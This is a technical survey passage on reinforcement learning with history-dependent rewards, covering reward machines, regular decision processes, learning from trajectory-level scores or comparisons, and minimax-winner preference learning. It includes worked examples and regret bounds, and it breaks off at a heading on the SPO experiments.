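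For equivalence queries, a human expert supplies an average reward that should be achievable. If the best policy for the proposed machine has a lower expected average reward, the machine must be wrong, and the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample. Otherwise, the agent follows that policy until a reward contradicts the machine. Rens and colleagues prove that, if the expert's value is achievable, the agent eventually learns a machine whose best policy has an expected average reward of at least that value. While the agent follows this policy, it either earns the expected average in the long run or finds a counterexample. Both results hold with probability 1, but neither gives a bound on the number of steps.

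In the lock with 20 steps and four actions, an agent that chooses at random among those actions and the reset enters the combination on about one attempt in 95 trillion. The expert's value also matters, because an agent asked for an average reward of 0 can settle for a machine that never gives a reward.

*Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020) presents an earlier version of the method that replaces equivalence queries with a list of test sequences. A finite list is enough if one knows a bound on the number of machine states. But a list that covers every lock must include every combination, so it also grows exponentially.

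Gaon and Brafman do not assume that the agent knows the transitions. Their agent learns an automaton with L* and runs Q-learning or R-max on the product of the environment and the current automaton. Whenever the automaton changes, the agent replays its stored histories through the new one to update its estimates instead of starting again. They prove that this method converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 if the reward depends on the history through a finite automaton, the underlying learner converges, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

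The proof assumes that the agent will eventually produce any sequence that L* queries. Some sequences are impossible, such as one in which a robot jumps across the room. In practice, Gaon and Brafman stop trying after a fixed number of attempts and record the answer as "no reward". This avoids waiting forever, but it can give L* wrong answers about sequences that are merely rare, and the theorem doesn't cover this case.

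Their other method, state merging, uses only the histories the agent collects. It arranges them in a tree with one state for each prefix, then merges states whose recorded outcomes don't conflict. An early wrong merge can ruin the result. Gaon and Brafman don't prove that this version converges, and they cite older results that explain the difficulty. Finding an exact automaton from arbitrary examples is computationally hard, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can PAC-learn automata from examples alone.

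In their experiments, neither method was always better. One slot-machine task rewarded pulling arm 1 four times and then arm 3, and the agent could easily produce any sequence of pulls. L* did much better than state merging on this task, and a memoryless learner earned no reward. In a 5×5 grid where a robot was rewarded for picking fruit after cleaning up all the stains, moves often failed, and L* built a large automaton that fitted only that map. State merging with R-max came close to the best policy after about 8 million steps, compared with 2 million for an agent given the correct automaton.

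On some grid tasks, ordinary learners without memory beat both methods. A robot can follow a good path without memory if it never needs two different actions in the same state.

### Inferring a machine from conflicting rewards

Hyde and Santos start from conflicts in the data. A conflict occurs when the same state, action and next state appear twice with different rewards. Under a deterministic reward, the two occurrences must have had different machine states. The method gives each recorded step a machine state before and after it, subject to these rules:

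- Every episode starts in the same machine state.
- The machine state after one step is the machine state before the next.
- The same transition from the same machine state always has the same reward and leads to the same next machine state.

An integer program searches for an assignment that satisfies all the constraints, starting with two machine states and adding another whenever no solution exists. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 if it differs from the previous action and 0 otherwise, and the first action gives 0. With two machine states, $a$ and $b$ would both have to lead from the start to the second state. But $b$ gives 1 after $a$ and 0 after $b$, so the second state would need two different rewards for $b$. A third machine state resolves the conflict because $a$ and $b$ can then lead to different states.

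Most methods for learning reward machines require a list of relevant events, such as "someone requested coffee", but this one does not. It can also use past rewards as memory, which helps when one reward depends on whether the agent received an earlier one. However, the search problem is large because each recorded step adds $K^2$ yes-or-no variables for a machine with $K$ states. With $K = 3$, 1,000 episodes of 20 steps need 180,000 variables.

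The constraints guarantee a machine that reproduces every reward in a finite log, but they do not bound how many episodes the log needs before the machine predicts rewards correctly on new histories. A log of failed attempts on the combination lock contains no conflicting rewards, so a machine that never gives a reward fits it perfectly. If rewards are random, the program would add unnecessary memory to fit the noise.

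### Regular decision processes

In 2019, Brafman and De Giacomo introduced regular decision processes (RDPs), in which both the dynamics and the rewards may depend on the state of a hidden automaton. An RDP has a finite set of automaton states $Q$, a starting state $q_0$, a transition function $\delta(q,a,o)$ and a distribution $e(q,a)$ over the next observation $o$, which can include the reward. As with a deterministic reward machine, the history determines the automaton state.

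Ronca and De Giacomo proved in 2021 that an agent can PAC-learn a near-optimal policy online in time polynomial in parameters that describe the process. One of these parameters measures how much the automaton's states differ in their observable behavior. Offline learning, which uses a fixed data set, depends on a similar quantity. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) describes RegORL, an algorithm that Cipollone and colleagues published in 2023. RegORL first learns the automaton from the data and then applies an offline learning method to the resulting Markov model. Its PAC guarantee requires that the data cover the relevant behavior well and that the distinguishability $\mu_0$ be positive.

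The quantity $\mu_0$ is the smallest distinguishability between any two automaton states that the agent could be in at the same step. The distinguishability of a pair is the largest difference, over all possible continuations, between the probability of a continuation from one state and its probability from the other, under the policy that collected the data. The required amount of data is proportional to $1/\mu_0$.

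RDPs can have polynomial bounds despite the combination lock because the bounds depend on this parameter, $\mu_0$. Suppose the data come from random actions on the lock with four actions and 20 steps. After one step, the states "one correct" and "made a mistake" can be told apart only if the remaining 19 actions are all correct, which has probability $4^{-19}$. So $1/\mu_0$ is about 275 billion. The bound is polynomial in $1/\mu_0$, which here grows exponentially with the horizon. Deb and colleagues (2025) replaced $\mu_0$ with a different measure because $\mu_0$ can shrink exponentially with the number of automaton states.

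### Checking whether the data can separate two models

If $\mu_0$ is zero, the guarantee doesn't apply, and we can't tell this from the data alone. Murjani and Patel give a narrower test of whether any amount of data from a given policy could distinguish two candidate models.

In the paper's simplest example, one model stores whether its first observation was "left" or "right", and the other stores nothing. The action "wait" produces a random observation in both. After the first step, the action "run" produces the stored observation in the first model but a random one in the second. A policy that always waits reaches every state of the first model, yet every history it can produce is equally likely under both models. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the models therefore stay the same, even after a million episodes. A single episode in which the agent waits, observes "left", runs and observes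 "right" would rule out the first model.

The test runs both automata side by side:

1. Start with both automata in their initial states.
2. For each action the policy might take, compare the two distributions of the next observation.
3. If they differ, stop and report the pair of states and the action.
4. Otherwise, follow every possible observation to new pairs of states and repeat.

If the search ends without finding a difference, no amount of data from that policy can distinguish the models. The running time does not depend on the horizon and is proportional to $|Q||Q'||A||O|$, where $Q$ and $Q'$ are the two sets of automaton states and $O$ is the set of observations. This holds as long as the actions the policy might take are the same after every history. The test agreed with a brute-force comparison on 3,700 pairs of models. It checked about a million pairs of states in 4.65 seconds.

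In three of the four test environments, $\mu_0$ was zero under the original policy, and adding the missing action sequences raised it to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/24. In the fourth environment, RegORL's condition held only because the policy reached a single automaton state at each step, so there was no pair of states to compare. The data still couldn't separate the two candidates, so data can meet the condition without identifying the model.

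Random exploration worked as well as the designed experiments in these four environments, where the missing sequences had only two to four steps. The designed experiments did better in longer corridors. With 25 episodes and a missing sequence of 8 steps, random exploration gave evidence favoring one model by an average factor of about 2.5, compared with about $10^{15}$ for the designed experiment.

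The designed experiment has this advantage because someone has already narrowed the possibilities to two models. An agent that knows a lock has one of two combinations can tell which is right by trying one. The experiment doesn't help an agent that still has a trillion candidates, and Murjani and Patel leave open how to check a whole class of models at once.

### Learning the memory and the policy together

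An agent can also skip identifying the automaton and learn whatever memory leads to more reward. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, let both observations and rewards depend on the entire history. At each step, the agent chooses a new memory state $S_t$ with probability $\nu_\theta(S_t \mid S_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, O_t)$, using its old memory, its last action and the latest observation. It then chooses an action with probability $\phi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$. Their theorem gives the gradient of the expected total reward $J$:

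$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R_{t:H}\,\big(\nabla \log \nu_\theta(S_t \mid S_{t-1},A_{t-1},O_t) + \nabla \log \phi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $R_{t:H}$ is the total reward from step $t$ to the end. The proof extends the basic policy gradient identity by treating each memory update as another action. As before, the agent can estimate the gradient from complete episodes without a model of the environment, so its memory doesn't have to predict observations.

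If the gradients and second derivatives of the log-probabilities are bounded, the average squared length of the gradient over $K$ updates shrinks at a rate of $H^{3.5}/\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithmic factors. With suitably decreasing step sizes, the gradient converges to zero with probability 1. A policy with zero gradient is a stationary point, but need not be a good policy.

Suppose the environment plays the first action of the two-action task by flipping a fair coin, and the agent can store one bit before it plays the second. Let $x_a$ and $x_b$ be the probabilities that it stores a 1 after seeing $a$ or $b$. Let $y_1$ and $y_0$ be the probabilities that it plays $a$ when the stored bit is 1 or 0. Its expected utility is

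$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(x_b - x_a)(y_1 - y_0).$$

If the agent stores random bits and its actions ignore them, both brackets are zero and so is the gradient. The agent earns 0.5, although 1 is possible, and to improve it must both store useful information and make its actions depend on it. Random errors will usually push it away from this policy. The combination lock is worse because the gradient is nearly zero for almost every policy. An agent can therefore satisfy the convergence guarantee without ever opening the lock.

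The finite-sample bound is also very loose. With 20 steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and a table of probabilities for memory states and actions, it guarantees an average squared gradient of 0.01 only after about $10^{16}$ episodes.

Kar and colleagues tested the method in five environments, including a maze with 11 locations but only 7 distinct views, a treatment task with hidden toxicity and drug resistance, and a pole-balancing task where the agent sees velocities but not positions. They compared it with two versions of an earlier method that trains its memory to predict what happens next. They trained each method for a million steps with 10 random seeds and took the best result from each run. The new method had the highest median of these results in all five environments.

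Scoring each run by its best moment favors methods whose scores fluctuate, and the new method's scores fluctuated a lot in the navigation tasks. But its average learning curves were also better. The experiments did not include an ordinary recurrent policy trained on reward, so they do not show how much the new design adds to that older approach. They also used neural networks and an adaptive optimizer, whereas the convergence theorem covers plain gradient steps.

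### Hidden states in human feedback

People who rate an AI system also have hidden states. A user who has lost patience with a chatbot may give a good answer a low rating, and the chatbot sees only the rating. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (Kausik et al., 2024) models such states as hidden variables that affect the reward. It proves regret bounds for algorithms that learn the environment's transitions, and these bounds improve on those for algorithms that treat the whole history as the state.

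Their model also allows feedback during an interaction. In the combination lock, rewards along the way turn an exponential search into a short one, and users' reactions after each reply could similarly help a chatbot. If a user's ratings drop right after the second repeated question, the repetition probably used up their patience. A single low rating after thirty replies would leave many more possible explanations.

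## Learning from one score or comparison per trajectory

A user's single rating of a whole conversation may be the sum of Markov rewards for each reply, or it may be impossible to split this way, like the score in the two-action task. If it is a sum, the agent only has to infer those rewards. Otherwise, the best policy may need memory, and the agent can learn to predict the rating from a reasonable amount of data only if something other than the Markov condition limits how the rating can depend on the conversation.

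### Recovering step rewards from totals

When the total is a sum of step rewards, Efroni and colleagues recover the parts by regression. Let $d(s,a)$ be the number of times an episode takes action $a$ in state $s$. The expected total is then $\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, which is linear in the unknown rewards $r$. Suppose one episode takes action $x$ three times and $y$ once for a total of 1.3, and another takes $x$ once and $y$ three times for a total of 2.3. Solving the two equations gives a reward of 0.2 for $x$ and 0.7 for $y$. Real totals are noisy, so the agent uses least squares on all past episodes:

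$$\hat r = \Big(\sum_k d_k d_k^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \sum_k d_k\,G_k,$$

where $d_k$ lists the visit counts in episode $k$, $G_k$ is the observed total, and the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse well defined.

The agent doesn't have to identify every reward. If the environment always forces $y$ to follow $x$, the totals determine only the sum of the two rewards, but the value of every policy also depends only on that sum. If $y$ follows $x$ only because of the agent's habits, the agent has to try them separately, because another policy might include one without the other.

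Efroni and colleagues give two ways to do this exploration. One picks the policy with the highest estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty about its visit counts. This bonus does not split into a sum over steps, so dynamic programming can't maximize it, and the resulting type of problem is NP-hard in general. The other, Thompson sampling, adds random noise to the estimated rewards, with more noise where the estimates are less certain, and then solves an ordinary MDP. That is computationally efficient. With unknown transitions, its regret over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps is of order

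$$S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{K}$$

up to logarithms, if $SA \ge H$. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, this improves on the trivial bound $HK$ only after about 13 million episodes. The corresponding rate with observed step rewards, $H\sqrt{SAK}$, does so after 40.

Part of this gap comes from the method. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) proves a regret bound of $\sqrt{H^6S^2AK}$, even if the rewards change arbitrarily between episodes. The paper lists the older bound as $\sqrt{H^7S^4A^3K}$, the form it takes when every step has its own copy of each state. In the example, the new bound is about 180 times smaller. With known transitions, the paper's bound is $\sqrt{H^4SAK}$, which matches a lower bound.

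None of this helps if the score is not a sum. If the four trajectories of the two-action task are equally common, least squares predicts 0.5 for all of them, however many episodes the agent has seen.

### One success label per episode

It is hard to say how much each movement of a robot contributes to folding a pile of clothes, but easy to check whether it has folded them. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, study an agent that receives only this kind of yes-or-no label. They assume a logistic model:

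$$P(y = 1 \mid \tau) = \mu\big(w \cdot \phi(\tau)\big), \qquad \mu(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is a list of $d$ features that the agent can compute for any trajectory, and $w$ is an unknown list of weights. Scores of −2, 0 and 2 give success probabilities of 12%, 50% and 88%.

This assumption replaces the Markov reward. The features may depend on anything in the trajectory, but the agent must know them in advance, so most of the difficulty is now in choosing them. A noisy version of the two-action task needs only one feature, equal to 1 if the actions differ and −1 if they match, and the agent learns a single weight. For the combination lock, a designer who doesn't know the combination needs a separate feature for each of the $A^H$ sequences. The regret bound grows with $d$, so it is again exponential in $H$.

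Even when the features add up over steps, the best policy may need memory, because the success probability is a nonlinear function of the total score. Suppose that at the last step an agent can either keep its score or gamble, with equal chances of gaining or losing 3. Gambling raises the chance of success from 5% to 25% if the score is −3, but lowers it from 95% to 75% if the score is 3.

The first algorithm of Chatterji and colleagues fits $w$ by logistic regression and estimates the transitions from visit counts. It adds a bonus for the uncertainty in each, then follows the history-dependent policy with the highest optimistic value. Up to logarithms and lower-order terms, its regret is

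$$\Big[H\sqrt{(H+S)SA} + H^2 + \sqrt{\kappa d}\,\big(d^3 + B^{3/2}\big)\Big]\sqrt{K}.$$

$B$ limits the length of $w$. The constant $\kappa$ is at least 4. It can grow exponentially with $B$ because a label carries little information when success is almost certain or almost impossible. With 10 features and the earlier sizes, the formula improves on the trivial bound $K$ only after at least 55 million episodes. With one feature for each combination of state, action and step, this takes about $10^{21}$ episodes.

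Finding the best history-dependent policy may also take too much computation, so Chatterji and colleagues give a second algorithm that runs in polynomial time. It requires features that add up over steps and don't overlap between steps, and the agent must be able to reach every direction in feature space. The bonus then splits over steps, so approximate dynamic programming works. But the agent has to keep exploring, and its regret grows as $K^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{K}$. The restriction on features also rules out the feature that solves the two-action task. The algorithm handles scores that aren't sums only if a sum determines them through the logistic curve.

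### Comparing two trajectories

The Bradley-Terry model works with any trajectory utility $u$, not only with sums of step rewards. The judge prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability $\mu\big(u(\tau_1) - u(\tau_2)\big)$. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) again assumes $u(\tau) = w \cdot \phi(\tau)$, where the features $\phi$ are known but need not be sums over steps. In each episode the agent runs two policies and learns which trajectory the judge preferred. Its regret for the episode is how far the two policies' expected utilities fall, on average, below that of the best policy.

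Their algorithm discards every policy that some other policy beats by more than the estimation error. It then runs the two remaining policies whose difference in utility is most uncertain. With known transitions, the regret is of order $d\sqrt{K}$, apart from logarithms and constants that depend on the size of the weights and features. The numbers of states and actions do not appear, and no algorithm can do much better in $d$ or $K$. With unknown transitions, the theorem gives

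$$\kappa d\sqrt{K} + H^2\sqrt{SAdK} + H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AdK},$$

although the paper's abstract states a different bound. The algorithm has to search all history-dependent policies, and Pacchiano and colleagues do not claim that this is efficient.

A policy can have a higher average utility than another and still lose most comparisons with it. Suppose one policy always gets a utility of 2, while another gets 30 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 3, but the first wins 79% of their comparisons. Pacchiano and colleagues avoid this conflict by defining the probability that one policy beats another as $\mu$ of the difference in their average utilities, which gives the first policy only 27%. Their proof that regret in utility and regret in preferences are equivalent relies on this definition, so it does not apply to the share of comparisons that a policy actually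 wins. That share matters more when no utility explains the comparisons.

### What offline data must cover

Often the agent has to learn from a fixed log of trajectories and their total rewards. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025), the agent picks the step-reward function from a known class $\mathcal{R}$ whose sums best match the totals. It then uses this function to fill in the missing step rewards and runs an ordinary offline algorithm. Errors in the fitted rewards may cancel in the log but not under a new policy. For example, the fitted reward may be 0.5 too high at one step and 0.5 too low at the next, and a new policy may take only the first of these steps.

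The obvious safeguard is to require that the log contain every trajectory the new policy might produce, in reasonable proportion. This is usually far too much to ask. Suppose there is one state per step, and the log comes from random choices among four actions for 20 steps. A deterministic policy takes each of its actions at most 4 times as often as the log does, but produces its full trajectory $4^{20}$ times as often, or about $10^{12}$. Jia and colleagues prove that the smaller ratio is the one that counts. If $C$ is the largest ratio for any state-action pair and $f(\tau)$ is the total error on a trajectory, then, up to constants and logarithms,

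$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[f(\tau)^2\big] \;\le\; H^3\,C\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[f(\tau)^2\big].$$

The proof uses the Markov property twice. Given the state $s_h$, what came before it in the log is independent of what comes after, and the error is a sum of an earlier and a later part, so

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(\tau) \mid s_h\big) = \mathrm{Var}\big(f(\tau_{<h}) \mid s_h\big) + \mathrm{Var}\big(f(\tau_{\ge h}) \mid s_h\big).$$

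If the total error is small, then at a state that is common in the log, neither the error accumulated before it nor the error after it can vary much between trajectories. A new policy that recombines pieces of old trajectories therefore can't accumulate a large error through such states. States where the error varies more are rare in the log, so a new policy with a small $C$ rarely visits them either. The argument does not work for the two-action task, because the value of the second action depends on the first, so the score can't be separated into earlier and later parts.

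Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determine how many more trajectories are needed when only total rewards are observed. For step rewards between 0 and 1, about $H^4C/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories are enough to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. On the same scale, the bound of Jia and colleagues is $H^5C/\varepsilon^2$. Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can improve on $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ in general, even with two actions and deterministic transitions. This bound is a factor of $H$ larger than when step rewards are observed.

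A rough calculation explains the exponent. A label between 0 and $H$ can have noise of order $H$, so after $n$ trajectories the estimated difference between two actions at a given step is off by about $H/\sqrt n$. Choosing wrongly at each of $H$ steps can lower the return by about $H^2/\sqrt n$ in total. With 20 steps, $C = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula gives 640,000 trajectories before constants and logarithms.

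Ren and Xie's algorithm is pessimistic: it evaluates each policy using a low estimate of its value that is still consistent with the data. The log therefore only has to cover the optimal policy, rather than every policy the learner might end up with, as in the simplest method of Jia and colleagues. However, each round of Ren and Xie's algorithm requires a joint search over reward and value functions, and the theorem assumes that this search succeeds.

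Comparisons can replace totals without changing the dependence on $H$ and $C$, but the range of utilities, $V$, then matters too. The error bound of Jia and colleagues includes a factor of $e^{2V}$, so the required number of comparisons grows at least as fast as $e^{4V}$. Raising $V$ from 1 to 2 multiplies that number by more than 50. They consider an exponential dependence on $V$ a basic feature of the Bradley-Terry model, since a comparison with a nearly certain outcome reveals little about the size of the difference in utility.

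Learning can require far more data if the score is a product instead of a sum. Ren and Xie prove that for tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, an offline learner may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, even with deterministic transitions and a constant $C$. In the combination lock, if the log comes from random choices between two actions, each step's action is correct half the time, but a complete success appears on average only once in $2^H$ trajectories. Until one appears, every label is 0. If the score instead counted the correct actions, each label would carry some information about every step.

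The problem is less severe if the log comes from a competent policy. A policy that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 36% of its 20-step episodes. For scores that are neither sums nor products, Ren and Xie define two coefficients that measure how much the score and its Bellman recursion blur differences between step rewards. If the score permits a Bellman-style recursion and both coefficients are moderate, a polynomial number of trajectories is enough.

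### Exploring with only final outcomes

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent collect its own data. Their bound replaces the coverage of a log with coverability, $C_{\text{cov}}$. This is the best coverage that any single data distribution could provide for all the policies under consideration, even though the agent doesn't know that distribution. For total rewards between 0 and 1, the agent needs about

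$$C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^3/\varepsilon^2$$

episodes, where $d$ now measures the complexity of the classes of reward and value functions. This is within a factor of about $H$ of a standard bound for observed step rewards. The same approach works for Bradley-Terry comparisons, with constants that depend on the model.

A class of limited complexity is not enough without coverability. The combination lock with four actions and 20 steps has $4^{20}$ candidate rewards, but bounds of this kind depend on the logarithm of that number, about 28. The search still takes hundreds of billions of episodes because $C_{\text{cov}}$ is $4^{20}$ when the state is the full history.

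The agent also has to fit its reward and value functions together. Chen and colleagues show that an agent that first fits a reward to the totals and then explores with it can get stuck where new episodes never correct its mistakes. Their joint optimization is computationally hard in general. If transitions are deterministic, they can simplify it, because the optimal action values $Q$ then satisfy

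$$\sum_{h=1}^H r(s_h,a_h) = \sum_{h=1}^H \Big[Q(s_h,a_h) - \max_{a'} Q(s_{h+1},a')\Big]$$

on every trajectory. The agent can fit $Q$ directly to the totals, without a separate reward function. This removes a nested optimization, though the remaining search may still be hard for a large class of functions.

Learning from totals alone can also require exponentially more episodes than learning from step rewards. Chen and colleagues construct two-step problems with known transitions and rewards that depend on $d$ hidden parameters. About $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough with step rewards, but with totals any algorithm needs a number that grows exponentially with $d$. Their proof relates the totals to a problem where the reward is constant unless the action points nearly in a hidden direction, which almost no action does in high dimensions. Step rewards can be informative even when their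 sum is not. For instance, if the first reward rises as an action approaches the hidden direction and the second falls by the same amount, each gives information about the direction but the total is constant. This result doesn't contradict the upper bound, because the coverability of the construction is exponentially large.

### Training language models

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the state is the prompt and all the text so far, each added token determines the next state. A score for the finished text then depends only on the last state and action, so it is a Markov reward given at the end. This holds even if the judge penalizes an ending that contradicts the opening. The failures of memoryless policies therefore don't arise here, but no state recurs within a text, and few recur between texts. With 50,000 possible tokens, there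 are about $10^{940}$ texts of 200 tokens, so bounds that grow with the number of states are useless.

The result on offline coverage also becomes much less useful. Jia and colleagues point out that the last state contains the whole text, so covering every state-action pair amounts to covering every trajectory. If a new policy makes each token of some answer 1.1 times as likely as the old one did, a 200-token answer becomes about 190 million times as likely. Their theorem therefore doesn't settle whether developers can do without labels for individual reasoning steps, the question that motivates the paper. The theorem would help more if a shorter state were enough, such as the list of results proved so far in a mathematical argument.

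Developers usually limit such changes with a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The best policy under this penalty is

$$\pi^*(\tau) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{u(\tau)/\beta}.$$

If utilities span a range of $V$, no text becomes more than $e^{V/\beta}$ times as likely as before. With $V = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is 55, whatever the text's length. If every candidate policy stays within this limit, coverability is also at most 55. The factor grows quickly as the penalty shrinks, reaching 485 million at $\beta = 0.1$. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, is based on the same formula. Jia and colleagues' guarantee for DPO assumes that all candidate policies satisfy a bound of this kind.

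The rest of the guarantee has to come from generalization, since the model must predict scores for texts that nobody has rated. The theory of Pacchiano and colleagues fits this case well because the transitions are known, so the bound depends on the number of features instead of the number of texts. If the features are 4,096 numbers from inside a neural network, $d\sqrt{K}$ falls below $K$ after about 17 million comparisons, ignoring constant factors. But the bound holds only if the utility is linear in those features. If the features don't encode whether a cited source exists, the model can't learn to value real citations from any number of comparisons.

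Developers can also derive step rewards from outcomes if they can restart generation from a partial answer. They sample several completions, check the final results, and estimate how good each step was. Jia and colleagues prove that the correct step reward is the advantage $Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$ of any fixed policy $\pi$, and that using $Q_\pi$ itself can fail. Suppose the left branch of a problem leads to a choice between outcomes worth 1 and 0, the right branch always leads to 0.8, and $\pi$ chooses at random.

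| Best path through | True outcome | Sum of $Q_\pi$ | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left branch | 1 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | −0.15 + 0.5 = 0.35 |
| Right branch | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.15 + 0 = 0.15 |

The sum of $Q_\pi$ ranks the wrong branch higher because it counts expected future reward again at every step. The advantages add up to the true outcome minus 0.65, the value of $\pi$ at the start, so their sum ranks the paths correctly.

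A developer can avoid the enormous number of texts by choosing among a few ready-made policies. In *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026), a coding agent picks one of $K$ steering policies at each turn, guided by possibly inaccurate predictions of their rewards, and observes only the summed reward when the task ends. The learner is compared with the best single steering policy in hindsight. However, because this is a bandit model, it does not represent how an early choice changes the code that later turns work with.

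## Intransitive preferences and the minimax winner

No utility function can represent majority preferences that form a cycle, so a Bradley-Terry model can't fit them exactly. One way to choose a policy from such data is to use the minimax winner, a randomized choice that no alternative beats more than half the time on average.

### Four kinds of winner

Suppose raters compare three trajectories, with these results:

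| | Beats $x$ | Beats $y$ | Beats $z$ | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | – | 70% | 20% | 45% |
| $y$ | 30% | – | 60% | 45% |
| $z$ | 80% | 40% | – | 60% |

A Condorcet winner beats every other option more than half the time. There is none here, because each trajectory loses to one of the others. A Copeland winner wins the most pairwise contests, but all three trajectories tie with one win each. The Borda winner is the option with the highest average win rate. Here it is $z$, with 60%.

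A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison also ranks $z$ first. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the best fit reproduces each option's average win rate on the data. In this example the fitted rewards are 0 for $x$ and $y$ and about 0.41 for $z$, so the model predicts that $z$ beats each of the others 60% of the time. That matches $z$'s average win rate, but $z$ actually beats $x$ 80% of the time and $y$ 40% of the time. A policy that maximizes this reward always plays $z$, so a rival that always plays $y$ beats it 60% of the time.

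The fitted ranking also depends on how often the raters see each trajectory. If $x$ makes up 10% of the trajectories drawn for comparison, and $y$ and $z$ make up 45% each, the model ranks $y$ first.

The minimax winner plays $x$, $y$ and $z$ with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Against $y$, it wins with probability

$$\tfrac16(0.7) + \tfrac12(0.5) + \tfrac13(0.4) = 0.5,$$

and the same calculation gives 0.5 against $x$ and $z$. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The most lopsided contest is between $z$ and $x$, so $y$ gets the highest probability.

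### Why a minimax winner always exists

Let $M(p,q)$ be the probability that a draw from mixture $p$ beats a draw from mixture $q$, minus the probability that it loses. Swapping the two mixtures changes the sign, so $M(p,q) = -M(q,p)$. This property is called antisymmetry. For finitely many options, John von Neumann's minimax theorem gives

$$\max_p \min_q M(p,q) = \min_q \max_p M(p,q) = v.$$

By antisymmetry, the middle expression equals $-\max_q \min_p M(q,p)$, which is $-v$. Therefore $v = -v$, so $v = 0$. A mixture $p$ that attains the maximum on the left has $M(p,q) \ge 0$ for every $q$, which makes it a minimax winner.

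The proof doesn't assume transitivity or anything about what the comparisons depend on. With finitely many states, actions and steps, there are finitely many deterministic history-dependent policies, so some mixture of them is a minimax winner for any preferences over trajectories.

If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only minimax winner, because it beats every mixture that includes anything else. But even when a utility explains the comparisons, the minimax winner may not maximize expected utility. For example, a guaranteed utility of 2 beats a 10% chance of 30 in most comparisons, although its average is lower. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) states that the minimax winner is the optimal policy whenever a reward explains the preferences. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023)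 adds the necessary condition that transitions are deterministic.

### Self-play with one policy

The usual way to compute a minimax winner is to train two policies against each other. This takes twice the memory, and training is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy playing against itself is enough, and call their method Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO).

Suppose the learner uses policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$ in turn, and in round $t$ its reward is its margin against $\pi_t$ itself. Let $R_T$ be its regret compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight. Then for any policy $\pi^*$,

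$$\sum_{t=1}^T M(\pi^*, \pi_t) - \sum_{t=1}^T M(\pi_t, \pi_t) \le R_T.$$

By antisymmetry, every term in the second sum is 0. Let $\bar\pi$ be the mixture that picks one of the $T$ policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Dividing by $T$ gives

$$M(\pi^*, \bar\pi) \le R_T / T.$$

If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the largest margin by which any policy can beat $\bar\pi$ shrinks to zero. A second player that started from the same policy would make the same updates, so training it is unnecessary.

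For tasks with several steps, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability after every history.
2. Give each trajectory a reward equal to its average margin against trajectories from the current policy.
3. For each history and action, compute the expected reward $Q$ of taking that action and then following the current policy.
4. Multiply the action's probability by $e^{\eta Q}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
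5. Return to step 2. After $T$ rounds, output the mixture $\bar\pi$.

In the example, the rewards in the first round are 0.13 for $z$ and −0.07 for $x$ and $y$, so the policy shifts toward $z$. As $z$ becomes more common, $y$ earns more because it beats $z$, and as $y$ becomes more common, $x$ earns more. The policy can keep cycling while its average approaches the minimax winner.

With a suitable learning rate, Swamy and colleagues bound the error by

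$$8H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|A|}{T}}$$

for $H$ steps and $|A|$ actions. The error is twice the largest margin by which any policy beats $\bar\pi$, so an error of 0.1 means that no policy beats it more than 52.5% of the time. With 20 steps and 4 actions, the bound guarantees this after about 3.5 million rounds. Each round updates an entry for every history. Even if the environment has only one state, there are about 370 billion histories at which the agent has to act.

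The bound also assumes that the learner knows the exact win rates. For a finite list of policies, the error still shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, even if the learner sees only one comparison per round. It shrinks faster, as $1/T$, if one policy beats all the others by more than some margin $\Delta$ and, in every other pair, neither policy beats the other by more than $\Delta$.

### The SPO experiments

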